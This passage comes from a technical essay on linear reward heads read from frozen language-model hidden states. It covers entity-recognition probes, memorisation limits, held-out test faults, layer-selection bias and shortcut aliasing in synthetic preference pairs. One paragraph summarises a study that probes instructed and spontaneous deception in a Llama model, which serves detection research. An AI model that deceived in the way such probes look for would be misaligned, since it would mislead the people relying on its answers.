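This suggests why the direct head failed, but the explanation is an inference because the post doesn't name the optimiser or the learning rate. The direct head may have moved too slowly or overshot, but it can't have been stuck in a bad local minimum, because the loss is convex. If kalomaze used Adam with the same learning rate for both heads, the direct head more likely moved too slowly. Suppose the rate was 0.000001, which would suit fine-tuning a whole network. In 100 steps, each weight of the direct head moves by at most about 0.0001, while PyTorch, a common software library, by default starts such weights at random values of around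 0.009. In the wide head, each entry of v moves by up to 0.004 from a starting value of around 0.006. The learned changes push the training margins in a consistent direction, while the random values largely cancel out, so changes of 0.004 would easily outweigh the random start, but changes of 0.0001 might not.

With plain gradient descent, the diagnosis would be the opposite, because the wide head takes smaller steps and the direct head would have overshot. Either way, a different learning rate should fix the direct head without 16.8 million parameters, but the post doesn't report testing this.

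### The scores

kalomaze gives these averages for the trained head:

| Question about | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Mean margin | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real researcher | Confident: +2.08 | Disclaimer: +0.36 | 1.73 | 100% |
| An invented researcher | Disclaimer: +1.88 | Confident: +0.50 | 1.38 | 100% |

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a mean margin of 1.73 into a probability of σ(1.73) ≈ 0.85 that the chosen answer wins, and a mean margin of 1.38 into σ(1.38) ≈ 0.80. The average probability over all pairs is the same or a little lower, because every margin is positive and σ flattens as positive margins grow. These probabilities imply an error in about one pair in six, but the head makes no errors on these pairs. The size of the margins depends largely on when training stopped, so this mismatch isn't a fault in the ranking.

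The post doesn't say whether the pairs behind this table were held out. On held-out pairs, 100% accuracy would support the claim that the head separates new pairs of the same kind, but on training pairs it would be almost no evidence, since a head of this size can usually fit even random labels on up to a few thousand pairs. The post does mention unseen data, but for a later stage in which kalomaze used the head to train Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. Those evaluations measured the trained model's answers, not the head's rankings.

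### What the flip rules out

Write a = 1 for a confident answer and a = −1 for a disclaimer. Write k = 1 for a question about a real researcher and k = −1 for one about an invented researcher. The chosen answer is always the one where a and k match, so that their product ak is 1. Any score that depends only on these two properties has the form

s = c + αa + βk + γak

The margin is 2γ + 2α on questions about real researchers and 2γ − 2α on questions about invented ones. The terms c and βk cancel because both answers in a pair respond to the same question. A bonus for every answer about a famous person therefore doesn't change the margin.

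A preference for confidence or for disclaimers doesn't help either. If γ is zero, the two margins are 2α and −2α, so the head gets one kind of pair right and the other wrong, and its accuracy is 50% when there are equal numbers of both. The same is true of a preference for anything else that comes with the prefilled note, such as brevity or a chatty tone, provided the note affects both kinds of answer equally. To rank both kinds of pair correctly, the head needs a γ larger than |α|.

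The four mean scores in the table give the coefficients c = 1.205, α = 0.085, β = 0.015 and γ = 0.775. On average, the match between answer and question affects the score about nine times as much as confidence does. The near-zero β is a little surprising, since the loss doesn't penalise a large β, but the loss doesn't favour one either because k never differs within a pair.

A linear head can't multiply a by k. If the only useful directions in the hidden state were one for confidence and one for whether the researcher is real, every weighted sum of them would have γ = 0 and an accuracy of 50%. The hidden state must therefore already encode whether the answer matches the question, or something that coincides with that in these data, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This could be a single natural property such as honesty, since a false denial of knowing Marie Curie and an invented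 biography both misreport what the model knows.

There are less interesting candidates too. A mismatch between two yes-or-no features is called an XOR, or "exclusive or". *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers the possibility that language models represent XORs linearly "by accident", as a by-product of some other useful computation. If so, a head could read the match from Qwen3-8B even if the model doesn't use it.

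The head might also have handled the flip by using traces of Wikipedia. The data for real researchers had Wikipedia text in context, and the post doesn't say whether that text shaped the questions, the answers or both. If it shaped the answers, a head could give 2 points to a confident answer with Wikipedia-like details, 1 point to any disclaimer and 0 to any other confident answer. It would then rank every pair correctly without any information about whether the model knows the person. But this head would give all disclaimers the same score, whereas disclaimers actually averaged 0.36 for real researchers and 1.88 for invented ones. The shortcut could produce that gap only if the head also applied a large penalty to all answers about real people, and nothing in the training encourages such a penalty. The table is therefore decent evidence that this shortcut isn't the whole explanation, though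 Wikipedia-like wording may still have contributed to the margin on real researchers.

### What "known" might mean

The flip forces the head to use some difference between the two kinds of question, but doesn't determine which one. The real researchers exist, are famous, have natural names and probably appear often in the model's training data. The invented ones lack all of these properties, except perhaps natural names. Because the properties coincide, which is called aliasing, no score on these data can show which of them the head relies on. Several recent studies have tried to separate them by probing whether a model recognises an entity, such as a named person, place or work.

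Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then analyzed the hidden state at the last token of the entity's name with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Across all four types of entity, some directions were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. The clearest were in the middle layers. One "unknown" direction responded to "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of the basketball player's name.

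In this design the unknown entities are real, so the labels can't reflect existence. The separation is also imperfect. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the best "known" and "unknown" directions on 800 held-out entities and measured AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745. A head trained for the purpose might do better than a single ready-made direction. Che and Li also compared questions that used an entity's common name with questions that used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the game *Battlefield Play4Free*. The common name activated the "known" direction more strongly and raised answer accuracy by 11 percentage points. Recognition seems to depend partly on the name itself and not just on the entity.

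In some models, how well a probe separates real from invented names depends heavily on fame. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested Bielik, a family of Polish language models, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous entities, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. For athletes, probes separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.99. They separated famous from obscure names just as well, although both groups were real. They separated obscure from invented names less well, at 0.82–0.91. A head trained only on famous and invented people could easily treat an obscure real researcher as invented. That may be desirable if the model knows nothing about the researcher, but it would be a mistake if the model knows a little and answers correctly.

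It is less clear whether the signal in Qwen3 tracks fame. In the twelve-model study that included Qwen3-14B, Brzezinka sorted 1,200 real Polish entities into ten bands by Wikipedia page views and added 240 invented ones. In the largest Bielik model, the probe's score rose with page views, with a rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order. In Qwen3-14B the correlation was only 0.11, yet a probe still separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.859, so it seems to detect whether an entity exists more than how famous it is. But only 16% of Qwen3-14B's answers about these entities were correct even in the most-viewed band, so its signal might track fame better for internationally known researchers.

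### Names, wording and staged disclaimers

Invented names can also be recognizable from their spelling. Brzezinka matched the invented names to the real ones in number of tokens, but a classifier given only short runs of letters still reached an AUROC of 0.786. The probes reached 0.859–0.934 in four models, so spelling can't account for all of their performance, though it could account for a good part of it. In Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues' *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the invented entities had conspicuous names such as "Norlandia". Probes on a small Gemma 2 model separated them from real ones perfectly from the fifth layer on. Even before the model had done any processing, the length of the name's embedding vector was enough for 83% accuracy. Odd names don't explain everything here either, because one part of the model also separated common from obscure real entities, with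 an AUROC of 0.993.

kalomaze doesn't describe how the researchers got their invented names or whether the names resemble those of the real ones. Better controls exist:

- Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, replaced real names with invented ones that suggest a similar background, such as an Australian-sounding name for an Australian cyclist. They also searched the training data of the models they tested. The real names typically appeared there between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of question, and the invented ones at most twice.
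- *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) uses invented researchers whose names return no search results and places them in the same kind of context as real ones.
- *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) builds pairs of questions in which only the name changes, from a real entity to a fictional one of the same type. This control also deals with differences in how the questions are worded.

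The wording is a concern in kalomaze's data because a detailed question about an invented person contains invented details, and a head could respond to those instead of the name. With background-matched names, Srinivas and colleagues still measured AUROCs above 0.90 for the recognition signal in models with more than two billion parameters, again at a layer just before the middle. It is therefore quite plausible that Qwen3-8B's hidden states contain a similar signal, but the table can't show whether the head uses it.

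The disclaimers may also be unusual because the model wrote them under instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) examined how instruction affects a different behaviour, deception, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on spontaneous deception reached 98% accuracy on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached 89% on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous deception. The gap was much larger when the probes had to identify the type of deception, and those trained on instructed examples correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. If disclaimers behave similarly, the head may be less reliable on a disclaimer that Qwen3-8B produces without the note.

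### Recognising a person and getting the facts right

None of the pairs contrasts a true answer about a real researcher with a false one. When the researcher is real, the confident answer is always the chosen one, so training never teaches the head to penalise a mistake about Marie Curie. The head might still penalise one if it reads honesty or accuracy, but if it reads recognition, a confident falsehood about a famous person should score about as well as the truth.

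A probe can detect that a name is familiar to a model even when the model answers incorrectly about the person. In Brzezinka's study of Bielik, a probe on the smallest model separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly. Yet a strict judge found that this model answered correctly in all five attempts for none of the 42 famous athletes, while the largest model did so for 19. Within the famous group, probes were much less dependable at separating athletes the model described correctly from those it got wrong. In the eight comparisons with enough cases of each kind, AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, and three were no better than the result of a shuffled-label test.

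*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) comes closer to ordinary confabulation, because the model produces the false names itself. The researchers asked models who wrote various academic papers and read the hidden state at the last token of each name. In Qwen3-32B, a probe separated correct names from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.814. Only 1,286 of about 48,000 names were correct. That AUROC is well above chance, but far below the near-perfect separation of famous people from invented ones.

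## How accurate such heads are, and how a held-out score can mislead

kalomaze's head ranked every pair correctly, but the post leaves open whether those were training pairs, which a head of that size can fit even with random labels. A perfect score on held-out pairs is better evidence, though it is compatible with a higher error rate than it seems to be, and a flaw in the test can make a weak head look almost perfect.

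### How many pairs a head can memorise

In 1965, Thomas Cover published a theorem on how much a linear classifier can memorise. If a coin toss decides which response counts as chosen in each of p pairs, there are 2^p possible labellings of the pairs' N-dimensional difference vectors. The theorem gives the number of labellings that some weight vector fits without error. It assumes that the difference vectors are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent.

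Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one vector at a time. Write C(p, N) for the number of labellings that a head can fit. When a new pair arrives, each of these labellings extends to at least one labelling of all p + 1 pairs, because the old weight vector ranks the new pair one way or the other. It extends to both if some weight vector fits the old labelling and gives the new pair a margin of exactly zero, since a tiny change to the weights then tips the margin either way. Fixing one margin at zero uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(p, N − 1) labellings. Hence

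C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

A single pair can always be fitted both ways, so C(1, N) = 2. Working back to that case gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

If p is no larger than N, the bracket contains every binomial coefficient for p − 1, and these add up to 2^(p−1). The total is then 2^p, so the head can fit every labelling. On Qwen3-8B, this holds for any 4,096 pairs in general position.

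The earlier two-feature example has three pairs, with differences (1, 3), (1, 2) and (0, 3). The formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 possible labellings out of 8. The two impossible labellings reverse either (1, 3) alone or both of the other pairs. Because (1, 3) equals (1, 2) plus a third of (0, 3), its margin must have the same sign as theirs whenever theirs agree.

Above N pairs, the share of possible labellings that a head with N weights can fit starts to fall, reaching exactly half at 2N pairs. The fall is very steep when N is large, so a head with 4,096 weights can fit about 98% of random labellings of 8,000 pairs, 50% at 8,192 pairs and 1% at 8,400. A perfect training score on 900 pairs therefore gives no information about the labels. A perfect score on 20,000 pairs would show that the labels follow some pattern in the hidden states, but not which pattern.

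### What a perfect held-out score bounds

Held-out pairs don't have this problem, but there are often few of them. If a head's true error rate is e, it makes no errors on n independent pairs with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A head that ranks 64 out of 64 held-out pairs correctly may still have an error rate of 4.6%, or about one pair in 22. If its error rate were higher than that, it would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty. By the same standard, ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 pairs without a mistake, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

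The formula applies to independent pairs, but synthetic contrast pairs are rarely independent. For example, 64 disclaimers and 64 confident answers to one question can be combined into 4,096 pairs. These all concern the same name, so if the head scores answers about that name badly, it may get most of the pairs wrong.

Suppose a test set has 10 questions with 64 pairs each, and the head ranks all 640 pairs correctly. If the pairs were independent, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.5%. If the pairs from one question always succeed or fail together, the test has only 10 independent results, and the head could fail on up to 26% of questions. Real cases usually fall between these extremes. If results for the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the usual statistical correction divides 640 by 1 + 63 × 0.1. The test is then equivalent to 88 independent pairs, and the limit is about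 3.4%. Adding questions therefore lowers the limit much more than adding completions per question.

### Kirin's corrected study

These limits assume that the test is sound. Kirin's study of human preferences shows how faults in a test can inflate scores. The first version reported that a linear probe on a frozen model picked the preferred reply in 84.5% of pairs, and that a nonlinear evaluator did so in 95.2%. The corrected figures are 61.5% and 64.7%. The third version, from November 2026, measures how much each fault changed the scores.

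The pairs come from HH-RLHF, a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Kirin trained the linear probe on 32,000 of them and tested it on another 8,000, which gives a 95% interval of 60.5–62.6% for its accuracy. The result is weak but real, since always picking the longer reply gets 51.8% of the same pairs right, and a regression on the lengths of the replies and of their hidden-state vectors gets 52.9%.

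The evaluator is a network with 4.7 million parameters that reads both replies together and gives a positive score when it favours the first. Kirin trained it with the replies in random order, but the first version tested it with the preferred reply always first. Repeating that test gives 94.9% accuracy, but putting the preferred reply second lowers accuracy to 19.2%. In 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator favours the first reply in both orders.

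This inflates accuracy. Suppose the evaluator gives a pair a score of +0.9 when the preferred reply comes first and +1.5 when it comes second. Half the sum of these scores, 1.2, is a bonus for being first. Removing the bonus leaves half the difference, −0.3, which means the wrong reply scores higher. The original test still counts the pair as correct because the score with the preferred reply first, 0.9, is positive. Kirin's remedy is to score every pair in both orders and count it as correct only if the preferred reply wins on average. The table gives the results after each pass through the training data.

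| Training pass | Preferred reply always first | Both orders | Average bonus for first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

The first version reported the evaluator after its second pass and attributed the later decline to the learning-rate schedule. Only the bonus had declined, not the evaluator's ability to tell the replies apart. Kirin had also checked for order effects by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. The scores before and after the swap had a correlation of −0.94, which looked reassuring, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

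A linear head that scores each response separately can't have this fault, because swapping the responses only changes the sign of its margin. The fault can appear in a probe on difference vectors if the probe has an intercept, and in any model that reads both responses at once.

Leakage between the training and test sets was another cause, and it explains the linear probe's 84.5%. The first version turned each pair into two rows, the difference d and its mirror image −d, then split the rows at random, so many test rows were mirror images of training rows. A probe without an intercept that gets d right also gets −d right, so those test rows added almost no information.

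A head can reach about 90% test accuracy on random labels if mirror-image rows are split between the training and test sets. Suppose 1,000 randomly labelled pairs each give two mirror-image rows, and a head with 4,096 weights is trained on 80% of the rows. By Cover's theorem, the head can fit every training row. About 80% of the test rows have their mirror image in the training set, so the head gets those right, and it guesses the rest. Its test accuracy is about 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%.

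The same mistake pushed another probe's accuracy below chance. This probe labelled single replies as chosen or rejected. For 74% of its test replies, the training set contained the other reply to the same conversation, which had the opposite label. The probe had learned features of particular conversations, so it tended to give each test reply the other reply's label and was right only 21.75% of the time. When both replies in each pair were kept on the same side of the split, the probe labelled 54.9% of replies correctly.

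Leakage can be prevented by splitting the data by whatever unit produced the rows, then checking that no unit appears on both sides. For Kirin the unit is the pair, but for a set like kalomaze's it should be the question or, better, the researcher, since two questions about the same invented researcher share a name. A second check is to swap chosen and rejected in a random half of the pairs before making the rows. The head should then score about 50% on a sound test, but it scores 90% on the leaky one above.

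The remaining fault made scores too low. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair differ only in the final reply, and the second version of the study cut off long conversations after 384 tokens. In 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, the cut removed every difference between the replies, and another 34 pairs were identical before the cut. All 649 pairs had a margin of exactly zero and were counted as errors, which gave a reported accuracy of 56.5%. Counting each tie as half correct raises the accuracy to 60.6%, as does removing the start of long conversations instead of the end. Kirin's check is to keep the end of the text, count the identical inputs and give half credit for ties.

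All three faults take little effort to find once someone looks for them, but the scores they produced had seemed plausible. Kirin's corrected results cover only one model family and one dataset. The probes average hidden states over the last 384 tokens, and a different reading point might give better results. A small nonlinear network that scores each reply separately reached 64.9% on the probes' test pairs. A linear probe with the same input, a compressed version of the hidden states, reached 62.5%, so restricting the probe to a linear function lowers accuracy by about two points here.

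### How other frozen heads score

Accuracy on human judgments varies widely with the data. In *JudgeBreak*, a 2026 benchmark with 95 evaluation settings that include creative writing, summaries and safety, linear probes on the frozen model Qwen3-32B average 78.1% pairwise accuracy. The best external judge, whether a reward model or GPT-5.4 without examples, averages 70.1%. The probes beat the best external judge in only 43 of the 95 settings, so their higher average comes from large wins in some settings.

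The largest differences between probes and reward models are in creative writing labelled by experts, where the probes reach 96% and the reward models get 11–15%. Reversing every ranking would turn a score of 11% into 89%, so the reward models evidently detect some difference between the better and worse texts but rank it the wrong way round. The probes train on labels from the setting, so they can learn which texts the experts prefer. Where annotators disagree about quality, no method does much better than chance. Accuracy is at most 57% on cross-cultural data from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbots, and on creativity ratings from the website Chatbot Arena.

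In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) found a similar spread using a single method. They trained small probes on the hidden states of 50 frozen models acting as judges, and compared the probes with the judges' own answers on eight benchmarks. They also measured how well response length alone predicts the label. The table shows averages over the 50 models for six of the benchmarks.

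| Benchmark | Length alone | Judge's own answer | Probe on frozen states |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 80% | 48.3% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 55.5% |

The probes are most accurate where length predicts the label well. On adversarial LLMBar, whose designers made the worse answer look better, removing length and eight other surface features lowers the probes' accuracy from 84.6% to 68.6%. With shuffled labels they get 50.7%, so the probes also use something besides those features. But a probe score of 85% or 91% on these benchmarks partly reflects how people assembled the pairs.

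On HH-RLHF, two frozen linear methods do somewhat better than the 55.5% in the table. Kirin's probe reached 61.5%, and a linear reward model in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) reached 66%. A fully fine-tuned GPT-2 reached 62%. Gao and Yang's linear model reads vectors from a separate model built to represent the meaning of whole texts, rather than GPT-2's hidden states, so the comparison mostly shows that good fixed features can beat an old, small model that learns its own, not that freezing is harmless.

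### Frozen or fine-tuned

A fairer test starts both methods from the same model. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of fine-tuning Qwen3-4B with linear probes on the frozen model. The task was to label single examples, not to rank pairs. Fine-tuning scored higher on all four benchmarks with probe results. The scores below use each benchmark's own measure, out of 100.

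| Task | Frozen linear probe | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful responses (BeaverTails) | 81.2 | 82.6–83.5 |
| Checking steps in mathematical solutions (PRM800K) | 76.7 | 80.3–82.1 |
| Checking whether a response follows an instruction (IFEval) | 83.5 | 94.6–95.8 |
| Checking what a contract says (ContractNLI) | 47.6 | 84.1–84.6 |

The gap is small for harmfulness, which is a broad property of a whole response, and large for contracts. The frozen model may not have represented the relevant clauses in a linear form, but the contract probes also had very little data. Each of the 17 probes checked one statement and was trained on only 423 contracts, while the fine-tuned models were trained on all 7,191 combinations of contract and statement together. Each probe's input was the hidden states of all the layers joined together, or 92,160 numbers per example. A linear classifier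 with that many inputs can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 423 examples in general position.

Other comparisons favour the frozen model. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on up to 5,000 examples of text quality and common-sense reasoning. With equal amounts of data, the probes on Google's Gemma 2 models beat both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only small added matrices. The fine-tuned models had to output their judgements as text. The researchers expect fine-tuning to overtake the probes once there are enough labels.

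Mukherjee and Sitaram got mixed results when they compared probes with fine-tuning. With 3,349 labels, their probe on a frozen 24-billion-parameter model got 75.3% of the test items right, while the fully fine-tuned model got 65.9%. But the model had scored 70.0% before fine-tuning, so the training had made it worse. They hadn't tuned the training settings and don't claim that probes beat a well-tuned model. In a separate comparison with the same number of labels for each method, LoRA fine-tuning averaged 72.4% and the probe 63.4%.

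The amount of data probably explains much of the disagreement. A linear head on a frozen model has little to learn and gets most of its accuracy from the first few thousand labels. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the frozen model did not improve with ten times as many training pairs, while the fully trained one kept improving.

### Choosing the layer on the test pairs

The *JudgeBreak* probes gain 8 points on average from choosing a good layer, and the best layers differ between model families, so anyone building a head has reason to try several layers. But the reported score can mislead if it comes from the same pairs used to choose the layer.

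Suppose none of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers contains the property, so all 36 heads perform at chance. On 100 test pairs, each head's score would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores were independent, the best one would average almost 61%. With 8,000 test pairs, it would average about 51%. The scores of neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real inflation is smaller, but the best score is still biased upwards.

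Choosing a layer on the test data inflates the score by amounts that range from trivial to serious. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), choosing among twelve layers this way raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the task. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a bias of at most 0.010 from its choice of layers. The effect was larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on separate data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer had seemed better than the model's output only because it was chosen on the test data.

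For a head on a language model with a large test set, the inflation is probably a point or two, which is too little to turn 61% into 95% but enough to decide a close comparison. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes on Qwen3-1.7B with simple baselines that use only features of the prompt. It compares the best probe score from 29 layers with the best of four baselines, so the probe would score slightly higher even if the hidden states contained no signal.

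Nested cross-validation removes the bias. It sets aside one part of the data for the final score only and chooses the layer by testing on portions of the rest, then repeats this with a different part set aside each time. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applied this method to 444 programming tasks and found that the choice of layer was unstable. Over 50 random splits, layer 30 was chosen 16 times and layer 29 was chosen 13 times. A simpler remedy, in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), is to choose the layer by cross-validation within the training data, keeping both members of each pair together.

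The same bias arises when someone uses test scores to make any other choice. Kirin's first version reported the training pass with the highest test score, which was also the pass whose score this bias inflated most. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched over layers, five ways of pooling tokens and several kinds of classifier, often with fewer than 100 examples for each of the five grades they predicted. They kept the combination with the best cross-validated score. That is a reasonable way to choose a combination, but the winning score overestimates accuracy on new examples.

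### Why 99% and 61% can both be right

Even after these corrections, heads often score close to 100% on synthetic contrasts but may score only about 60% on human preferences in a sound test. Part of this gap comes from errors in the labels. Suppose that each pair has a right answer and that each rater independently gets it wrong with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability (1 − q)² + q². Mukherjee and Sitaram report that people agree 64.6% of the time on MT-Bench, which implies that q is about 0.23. A head that always found the right answer would then match a rater's label only 77% of the time. Maiya and colleagues report 80% agreement, probably because they treat ties differently, and that figure raises the limit to 89%.

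A head that is right 99% of the time would therefore score about 76% against raters with q = 0.23. This also explains how a probe can reach 75.6% on MT-Bench when people agree with each other less often than that. But rater errors don't fully account for Kirin's 61.5%. If HH-RLHF's raters were equally unreliable, the probe would still find the right answer in only about 71% of pairs.

People also choose for different reasons, which accounts for the other part of the gap. A procedure that inserts a disclaimer changes much the same thing in every pair, so the difference vectors share a direction and one weight vector is enough. A person, by contrast, may prefer one reply for its accuracy and the next for its tone, and another person may have the opposite taste.

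A head's accuracy depends on how consistently the pairs are labelled, as well as on what the hidden states encode. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ by 3 units along one fixed direction, and each of the 4,096 numbers in the difference also varies at random with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A head is trained on 900 pairs by pointing w along their average difference, which is where the first step of gradient descent goes. If a rule always labels the same end of the fixed direction as chosen, margins on new pairs average 9.0 with a standard deviation of 3.7, and the head ranks 99% of the pairs correctly. If people choose that end in only 65% of pairs, accuracy falls to 61%, although the hidden states separate the two kinds of response equally well. Even with unlimited training data, the second head couldn't get above 65%.

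Gao and Yang produced something close to this with real text. They had GPT-4 write two answers to each prompt, one for an elementary-school child and one for a PhD student in the field, and simulated readers who preferred one or the other. An algorithm sorted the chosen-minus-rejected differences into two groups without knowing which reader had made each choice. One group was 95.6% PhD preferences and the other was 93.1% elementary-school preferences. The difference between the answers was therefore easy to read from the vectors. But if the two kinds of reader were equally common, a single head that rewarded either style would agree with their choices only about half the time.

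## Which property a synthetic contrast teaches

Heads do well on synthetic contrasts because the procedure that generates the pairs changes much the same thing in each one. This consistency also makes it hard to tell what a head has learned. A procedure that always changes the intended property usually changes other things too, and a head can reach 99% accuracy by reading any of them.

### Shortcuts and aliasing

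A shortcut is a property that the label doesn't name, but that predicts the label when the two responses are compared on it. Two properties are aliased in a dataset if, in every pair, the chosen response has more of both than the rejected one, less of both, or the same amount of both. For example, honesty and brevity are aliased if the response that admits ignorance is also the shorter one in every pair. A head that reads only brevity and a head that reads only honesty will then rank every pair identically, so they will have the same accuracy however many pairs the dataset contains.

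When two properties partly overlap, only the pairs where they disagree can separate them. If honesty and brevity agree in 99% of pairs, a head that reads only brevity can score 99%. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calculates how much test data such a comparison needs. Collecting 25 disagreements takes about 500 cases at 95% agreement and 2,500 at 99%, and is impossible at 100%.

### Why held-out pairs cannot settle it

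The argument has three premises:

1. Training finds a direction that separates chosen from rejected responses. The loss contains only their hidden states, so renaming the label from "honest" to "brief" would leave every weight the same.
2. The way people build the pairs determines which properties differ between the two sides.
3. Held-out pairs come from the same procedure, so properties that coincide in the training pairs coincide in them too.

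It follows that held-out accuracy cannot show which of the coinciding properties the head reads.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) illustrates the first two premises. For each concept, it uses about 250 pairs of passages, one expressing the concept and one meant to lack it. When people checked the pairs for moral valence, they accepted them in only 45% of their ratings, because the second passage was often morally bad instead of morally neutral. The pairs still separated cleanly, so the separation did not reveal that their direction runs from good to bad, which is a different property from having moral content.

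The first premise needs qualifying because the head may read a mixture of properties when several of them separate the pairs. The third premise is true of a random split but not of every test set, so we can avoid the problem by using a test set for which it is false. The argument shows only that the score is ambiguous, and the head may well be reading the intended property.

Resolving the ambiguity requires cases where the candidate properties disagree. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) uses such cases to test probes meant to detect correct answers. When prompted to judge its own answers, a model is usually right, so a probe could be reading either correctness or the model's judgement. The informative cases are wrong answers that the model judges correct, such as 14 × 14 = 197, and correct answers that it judges wrong. In these cases, a probe that reads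 correctness should score the correct answers higher, while one that reads the model's judgement should score the wrong answers higher. Self-judgement proved to be a substantial source of ambiguity, even in probes that transferred from one subject to another.

### Captions with damaged facts

Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of pairs matters. In their main design, the chosen response is a person's caption of an image, and a program makes the rejected one. For half the pairs in their 15,000-pair set, the program changes a single colour, number, size or spatial word, so that "two brown horses beside a red fence" becomes "two brown horses beside a blue fence". For other pairs, it replaces all such words, splices in the end of another caption, or shuffles the sentences and drops some. In 8% of pairs, the rejected response is the caption of another image.

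Training only on pairs whose rejected caption comes from another image teaches a model very little. A 2-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 99% accuracy on such pairs but 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, a set of preference pairs about images. The untrained model scored 56.3%, a difference within sampling error, so the training did not help. This run trained the whole model, not just a head. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with heads that score generated pictures. Heads trained with rejected pictures from unrelated prompts reached 93–100% on pairs of that kind, but 52.7% on a benchmark where always giving the more common answer gets 53.2%. Heads trained with rejected pictures from the same prompt with one detail changed reached 79–85% on their own pairs and 56.0% on the benchmark.

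A simplified model by Li and colleagues shows why unrelated captions fail to teach accuracy. It assumes that 90% of captions are accurate, whatever their topic. A caption borrowed from another image is then as likely to be accurate as the original it is paired with, and only topic consistently separates the two. The best possible scorer therefore learns to match topics to images and gives accurate and inaccurate captions on the same topic equal scores. If the original is instead paired with an edit that keeps its topic but reverses its accuracy, the original is the accurate one in 90% of pairs. The best scorer then scores accurate captions higher than inaccurate ones by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

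Accuracy on a head's own pairs mostly reflects how easy those pairs are. These four heads all read the same layer of the same frozen model:

| Training pairs | Held-out pairs of the same kind | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word changed | 82.0% | 67.3% | 70.9% |
| Three words changed | 97.3% | 67.3% | 71.3% |
| All editable words changed (13.6 on average) | 99.6% | 68.1% | 70.7% |
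| Curated preference pairs | 55.1% | 57.7% | 66.0% |

Changing more words raises the first score by almost 18 points and leaves the other two unchanged. The head trained on curated pairs looks nearly useless on its own data, but it scores 66% on VL-RewardBench. Some of that benchmark overlaps with the head's training data, but the head scores slightly higher, 67.2%, on the pairs that don't overlap.

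Tuning the training settings doesn't help either. Li and colleagues tried 540 combinations of learning rate, score scaling and weight decay. All of them scored at least 99.5% on held-out pairs of the same kind, so those scores were of little use for ranking them. Choosing the combination by benchmark score instead of held-out score changed the benchmark result by 0.03 percentage points.

The choice of layer mattered, and it was the only step for which Li and colleagues used human labels. They chose layers by accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, and the 4-billion-parameter model's 5.8-point gain over the last layer was measured on that same benchmark. On VL-RewardBench, which they didn't use to choose layers, the gain was 2.1 points overall and 7.4 points on questions about hallucination, meaning descriptions of things that aren't in the image.

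### Two heads with the same score

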